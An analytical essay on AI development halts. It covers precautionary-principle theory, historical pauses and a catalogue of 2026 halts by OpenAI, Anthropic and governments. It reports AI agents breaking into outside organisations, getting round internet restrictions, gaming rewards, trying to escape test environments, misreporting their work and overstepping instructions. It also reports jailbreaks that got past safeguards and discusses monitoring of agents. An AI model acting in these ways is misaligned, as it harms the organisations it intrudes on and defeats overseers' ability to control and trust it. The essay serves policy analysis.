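*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) sets out an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm later when they don't know how large or likely it is. The biology developer would give up six months of deployment to keep such an option, since it could still decide never to release its model. A company that lets people download a model loses this option. One that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it later, though it can't take back what users have already learned.

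He also proposes a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which recommends special precautions against the worst outcomes when catastrophe is possible. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives these reasons for it:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
- Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits would come much later.
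- Risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they don't.

Each reason applies reasonably well to AI. Baum feared that organisations would consider only the most likely scenarios, a developer pays for a halt immediately, and there are no accident statistics for AI-assisted epidemics. The last reason also addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that forecasts are unreliable, because Sunstein treats missing probabilities as part of the case for precaution.

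The narrower principle still has a weakness, because halting might also contribute to a catastrophe. A careful company that stops could leave the lead to a reckless one, or delay a model that would have helped defenders find a virus sooner. If a catastrophe is possible either way, a principle about catastrophes gives no more guidance than the strong form does. People would have to judge which danger has the more credible mechanism and the better evidence. The principle also doesn't necessarily require a halt, since safeguards like those of 2025 would count as special precautions.

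### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

AI researchers have had a version of this argument too. In September 2024, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" needs evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard". The 17 researchers feared that important legislation might do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't clearly understand the risks. Newsom vetoed the bill five days later and also called for an evidence-based approach.

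The researchers wanted governments to act before a disaster. They asked for more transparency, tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and a system of early warnings. They also proposed a blueprint, close to an if-then commitment, that would match policy responses to possible findings, which could be specific model capabilities as well as demonstrated harms.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that setting the standard of evidence too high can prevent people from getting the evidence. Companies disclose what suits them, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

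The space shuttle Challenger shows why a good record can mislead. It flew nine times without disaster and exploded on its tenth flight. The nine successes were weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a one in ten chance of failing on each flight would survive nine flights 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that poor evidence is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because such rules produce information and cost fairly little. But they accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules.

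An order to halt a system is substantive regulation, so the two groups are closer on halts than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think the quality of the evidence matters. They differ more about what governments should do first. Casper and colleagues call the milestones proposed by Bommasani's group unworkably vague and list 15 goals of their own, including a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and documents describing how a developer would shut a system down.

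By their count in February 2025, the EU had at least partly met 14 of the 15 goals, and the United States had fully met one, by setting up a government institute for AI. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have since added publishing and reporting requirements. Such rules can reduce the guesswork in a later decision to halt.

Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose. Bommasani and colleagues should have disclosed those ties, but their argument should still be judged on its merits.

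After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Fei-Fei Li, one of the 17, helped lead it. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), treats modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as observed harm. A government that takes this view can demand good evidence without limiting halts to cases of imminent or demonstrated harm.

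### Three halts from other fields

Scientists and governments have stopped risky work on incomplete evidence before. These halts differ in what set them off, how much proof they needed and how they could end:

| Halt | Trigger | Proof | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | possible hazards of certain experiments | scientists' judgement, with very little data | a conference, then rules on containment |
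| US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | laboratory accidents and a dispute about altered flu viruses | nobody had to show that a particular project was dangerous | a review of risks and benefits, then approval case by case |
| Suspension under US pesticide law | an "imminent hazard" | the agency makes an initial case, then the maker must show safety | the end of proceedings to cancel the pesticide's registration |

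In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The group acknowledged that they were worried about potential harm and had little data. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched the expected danger. One containment method was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

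The feared accidents did not happen, and US authorities later relaxed the rules. The moratorium may therefore have been a mistaken halt, but it did little harm, since it delayed a limited set of experiments by several months. It was also easier to arrange than a halt in AI would be, because the scientists who called for it worked in the field, few laboratories could do the experiments, and nobody had a product on sale.

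Gain-of-function experiments change a microbe, for example to make it spread more easily, often to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. That summer, staff at one federal laboratory may have been exposed to anthrax, and workers at another found forgotten vials of smallpox. Both incidents made it harder to trust assurances about laboratory safety, though neither involved the kind of experiments the government paused.

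The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for proposals to create more dangerous pathogens. It had lasted more than three years and was hard on the researchers, but it covered only work that the US government paid for, so a company or a foreign laboratory could carry on. A halt by one AI developer likewise leaves other developers free to continue.

Pesticide law has the most detailed rules about proof. A company must register a pesticide before selling it, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can start proceedings to cancel the registration if there is a substantial question about safety. Because cancellation can take more than a year, the EPA can suspend the pesticide in the meantime to prevent an "imminent hazard".

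The federal appeals court in Washington interpreted the phrase "imminent hazard" in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), a case about the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. The judges warned against limiting the phrase to a crisis. They thought it enough that serious harm was substantially likely during "the year or two" that the proceedings might take.

If an organisation read "imminent" in the NIST sentence this way, imminent harm would cover much more than a hospital about to switch on faulty software. It still might not cover the biology model, because a 1 in 1,000 chance is hardly a substantial likelihood. Catastrophic risk would remain useful as a separate ground for very large but improbable harm.

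The D.C. Circuit also allowed the EPA to weigh a pesticide's benefits, and noted that the agency could suspend some uses or limit quantities instead of stopping all use. The EPA had already refused to suspend DDT, partly because it expected farmers to switch to highly toxic alternatives that would poison people. This is the problem Sunstein describes, where there are risks on both sides, and regulators dealt with it by comparing them.

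In a later case about heptachlor and chlordane, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had to present an initial case, after which the manufacturer had to persuade it that the product was safe. An administrative judge had recommended against suspension because he would not find that the chemicals were "conclusively" carcinogenic in laboratory animals. The head of the EPA overruled him, and the court upheld that decision for most uses. The agency's evidence had to be substantial but did not have to be conclusive, and studies of mice and rats, together with residues in people's food and bodies, were enough.

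Splitting the burden this way would suit AI better than either pure rule. An evaluator would first have to produce credible evidence of a specific danger, such as the biology model's 28-point effect on novices' plans. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards worked or that the remaining risk was acceptable. This would prevent a critic from stopping a translation app by imagining a disaster, or a developer from releasing a suspicious model just because the proof of danger was incomplete.

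The main drawback is that the procedure is slow. In the heptachlor case, the EPA ordered the pesticides suspended about five months after announcing that it intended to do so. According to a US Department of Justice brief, a manufacturer can keep a suspension from taking effect by requesting a hearing, which the agency must expedite. Suspending aldrin and dieldrin took far longer. Environmentalists asked for a suspension in December 1970, and the EPA refused twice. As the D.C. Circuit recounts, the agency changed its mind only in August 1974, after new evidence appeared. The court upheld the suspension the following April in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975). An AI developer might release several new models in that time, so a similar procedure for AI would have to let regulators hold a model back while they heard the case.

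## What has led developers and governments to halt

In 2026, AI companies stopped work much faster than the EPA acted on aldrin, and they usually restarted within weeks. Most of the well-documented halts that year were at OpenAI and Anthropic, and few stopped all work. A company might withhold a model from the public while its own staff kept using it, or stop training without its customers noticing. All of these count as halts because the NIST sentence covers development as well as deployment, though some were far more burdensome than others.

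### Models withheld because of what they could do

In early April, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. Selected outsiders, including AISI, still had access. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated takeover of a company network. Anthropic was worried about what attackers might do with the model, so catastrophic risk is the closest of NIST's grounds for halting.

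Two months later Anthropic found a way to offer a model of this kind to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, share one underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who found a small gap would still be some way from anything dangerous.

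Anthropic also stopped some of its own work in April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was worth stealing. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

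On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and let the rest continue.

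On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level but judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI decided to release the most advanced cybersecurity features first to a small group of testers, then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

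Of all the halts in 2026, this one came closest to an if-then commitment. OpenAI had defined the threshold before it had the model, and it acted on suspicion instead of waiting for proof. But it also decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests disguised to get past it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got past the model, though separate filters should catch some of those.

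### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

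Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that several less capable ones found the same flaws and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the uplift from this gap was close to zero, and the suspension was probably a mistake. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and officials had to act before anyone had compared the models.

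To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

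Catastrophic risk is again the closest NIST ground, but the order fits it badly, because a safeguard gap that lets someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous when the user is American. Export controls were probably the quickest legal tool available, and they cut off all users only because Anthropic couldn't tell which ones were American.

Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a new way around a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that scores each method on four questions:

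- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

The Amazon method would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests were sound. An agreed scale like this could have spared users most of the suspension, as long as someone other than the developer did the scoring.

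### Pauses after agents broke into real organisations

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. In response, OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

OpenAI discovered a far more serious failure that month, when it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately barred its most advanced models from any work in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

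OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Before resuming, it isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

One of its new rules reverses the burden of proof. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule makes sense because a mistaken pause of a few hours does little damage.

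OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence about Astra, which had no part in the attack. It is hard to tell how much each contributed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI did not consider the new safeguards a direct response to Hugging Face. Elsewhere, OpenAI said the training pause fulfilled its commitment to slow or stop when it finds a safety risk unacceptable, and dated the pause from the attack.

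On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. AISI reported another incident with an Anthropic model a few days later. In response, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own cybersecurity tests, and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

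By 31 August both kinds of test were running again, with new rules for outside testers and a filter that blocks attempts to escape from the test environment. Most of the training had also resumed, but some high-risk tasks remained on hold until staff could review them by hand, and others until a better filter was ready.

These incidents caused actual harm, but NIST's ground for halting over actual harm requires the harm to be severe and still occurring. Anthropic found that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions before it contacted them, which suggests little obvious damage. The intrusions were also over by the time the company paused. Anthropic paused mainly because the incidents were evidence of what its models might do next.

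The incidents offer some encouragement to people who would rather learn from accidents than forecast them. They were small enough to survive, and two leading companies learned enough from them to change what they did. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the incidents revealed.

Anthropic then investigated a suspected cause by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that could reward cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, misbehaving more than Anthropic's public models did. The company had found the underlying problem earlier in the year. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them.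 Some faulty tasks still got past the repaired system.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's improved controls failed on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report. An agent in a training run was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it found a gap and used it to send questions to a public chatbot, which correctly named the capital of France.

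The monitoring system raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule from August applied, they were about two hours late.

OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models. It had based its argument that this work was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, and the agent had just shown otherwise. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

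Before resuming, OpenAI had required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack its own systems in search of others. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and some faulty settings, and a few of these let them reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on 1 October. This was a good use of a halt, because what the company learned made its later work safer.

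None of NIST's three grounds covers this case. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the agent harmed anybody or was about to, and the question about France was not catastrophic. OpenAI stopped because it had lost its reason for believing that the risks were sufficiently managed. In the six-step commitment for the biology model, this halt would fall under the last step, because a safeguard the company relied on turned out to be missing. Under a rule of halting only for imminent or demonstrated harm, the training could have continued, and the company would have had less reason to look for the other weaknesses.

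### GPT-6.1 Astra

While that pause was still in force, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its main model, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company's own testing found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users.

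Jain did not mention a catastrophe in his explanation, and the tests were not incidents, so this halt also falls outside NIST's three examples. It could still come under the general wording about unacceptable risk. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since an assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product. Missing the release date had a downside for OpenAI, because Anthropic launched a competing model on the same day. But OpenAI did not lose its whole investment, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that it kept the base model and would train it further for later versions.

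### Anthropic's pause pledge and its November delay

In February 2026, six months before its August pauses, Anthropic dropped the promise in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

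One can reasonably argue for such a condition because a halt by one developer achieves less when its rivals carry on. But it also means Anthropic need not pause when the race is close, which is when every company is most tempted to skimp on safety. Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's broadest halt of the year. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

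UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay "was not caused by any safety-related incidents" and that the company had acted to reach a higher standard of safety. He was also worried that models might soon be able to create their successors without human involvement. That makes catastrophic risk the closest ground for the delay, although he said current models did not yet pose this danger.

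During the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It reported fixing over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which made up for some of the lost time. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company itself will judge whether it has done enough.

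Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait.

Anthropic had joined the stock market 11 days before the announcement, so it had new shareholders to consider. Amodei called the delays costly, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the share price rose on the news. The rise counts against the assumption that investors always punish caution, but it doesn't prove that they reward it, because a newly listed company's share price moves for many reasons.

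Nolan also notes that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. The November delay addresses part of that criticism, since the company paused even though no binding promise required it to. But Anthropic chose the length, the exceptions and the test for resuming, and can change them all, whereas the old pledge would at least have given outsiders a commitment to hold it to.

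Amodei still rejects a general pause in AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay announcing the delay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes his reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". That is a halting rule based on catastrophic risk, but it has no threshold outsiders could check.

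### What governments can order

The order against Fable 5 is the clearest case in 2026 of a government halting a leading model. The European Commission has a power designed more directly for this purpose under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring such a request.

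The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Act thus treats potential catastrophe as a sufficient reason to intervene, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributes any of its 2026 halts to the Commission. If the new power affected the companies at all, it probably gave them another reason to be careful.

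The United States mostly chose voluntary measures. On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). These measures could make a company more likely to notice a reason to stop, but the accord is not legally enforceable and came too late to explain the summer's halts.

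By November Amodei had gone considerably further and proposed a federal law that, according to UA.News, would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous. A few hours after his essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities.

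A court might also order a halt. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and later asked for a temporary injunction to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. The injunction would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the stronger forms of the precautionary principle do.

### How many halts rested on catastrophic risk alone?

The main halts of 2026 compare as follows:

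| Halt | What stopped | What set it off | Closest NIST ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | public release | possible misuse in cyberattacks | catastrophic risk |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | all access | a reported way past the safeguards | catastrophic risk, at most |
| OpenAI's long-running model, by July | internal use | failures that tests had missed | realised harm, if severe enough |
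| OpenAI, July to August | some use of models, then training | the Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra | realised harm and catastrophic risk |
| Astra, August | some internal work, then public access to some features | possible Critical cyber ability | catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic, August | cyber tests and some training | unauthorised access to real organisations | realised harm, if severe enough |
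| OpenAI, September | training, testing and tool use | a failed safeguard | none |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | public release | deception and overreach in tests | none |
| Anthropic, November | pretraining and public releases | a wish for higher standards | catastrophic risk |

By this count, four of the nine halts were based only on the potential for catastrophe. Three followed something going wrong in use, and one had both causes. In the remaining case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results that did not point to a particular catastrophe.

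The four decisions depended more on incidents than they appear to. OpenAI restricted work on Astra less than a month after discovering what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and Amodei announced his delay after a summer and autumn of similar news. Either company might have acted more slowly if nothing had gone wrong. Only the decisions about Mythos Preview and Fable 5 came before those disclosures, and the government made the one about Fable 5. Anthropic's April decision about Mythos Preview is therefore the best evidence that a developer will withhold a model purely because of what it might do.

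The record fits the rule of halting only for imminent or demonstrated harm even less well. Incidents clearly influenced these companies, and at least until November they stopped more training because of incidents than because of warnings. But hardly any of the incidents involved harm that most people would call severe, with the possible exception of the attack on Hugging Face. Read strictly, this rule would have required at most one of the nine halts.

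Thresholds fixed in advance worked well for Astra, where OpenAI had a definition ready, but were less useful in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had based its thresholds mainly on what models can do, and its agents' behavior showed that it also needed rules for what models do during training and testing. In August, citing signs of progress in its coming models, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

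This account relies heavily on the companies' own explanations, which outsiders can seldom check. A company may stop for safety, for fear of regulators, or because the product isn't ready, and safety is the reason that makes it look best. In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported then that two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

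The outside review of the Hugging Face attack was also limited. According to a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed access to only one week of data. Fortune (2026) reports that the review also left out a separate breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Some incidents and halts may never become public. KTVU notes that Google disclosed in September, only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Researchers at Nightingale found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had spent weeks posting messages to one another on a German website. According to Fortune, the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down, which would be a halt that the company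 did not announce.
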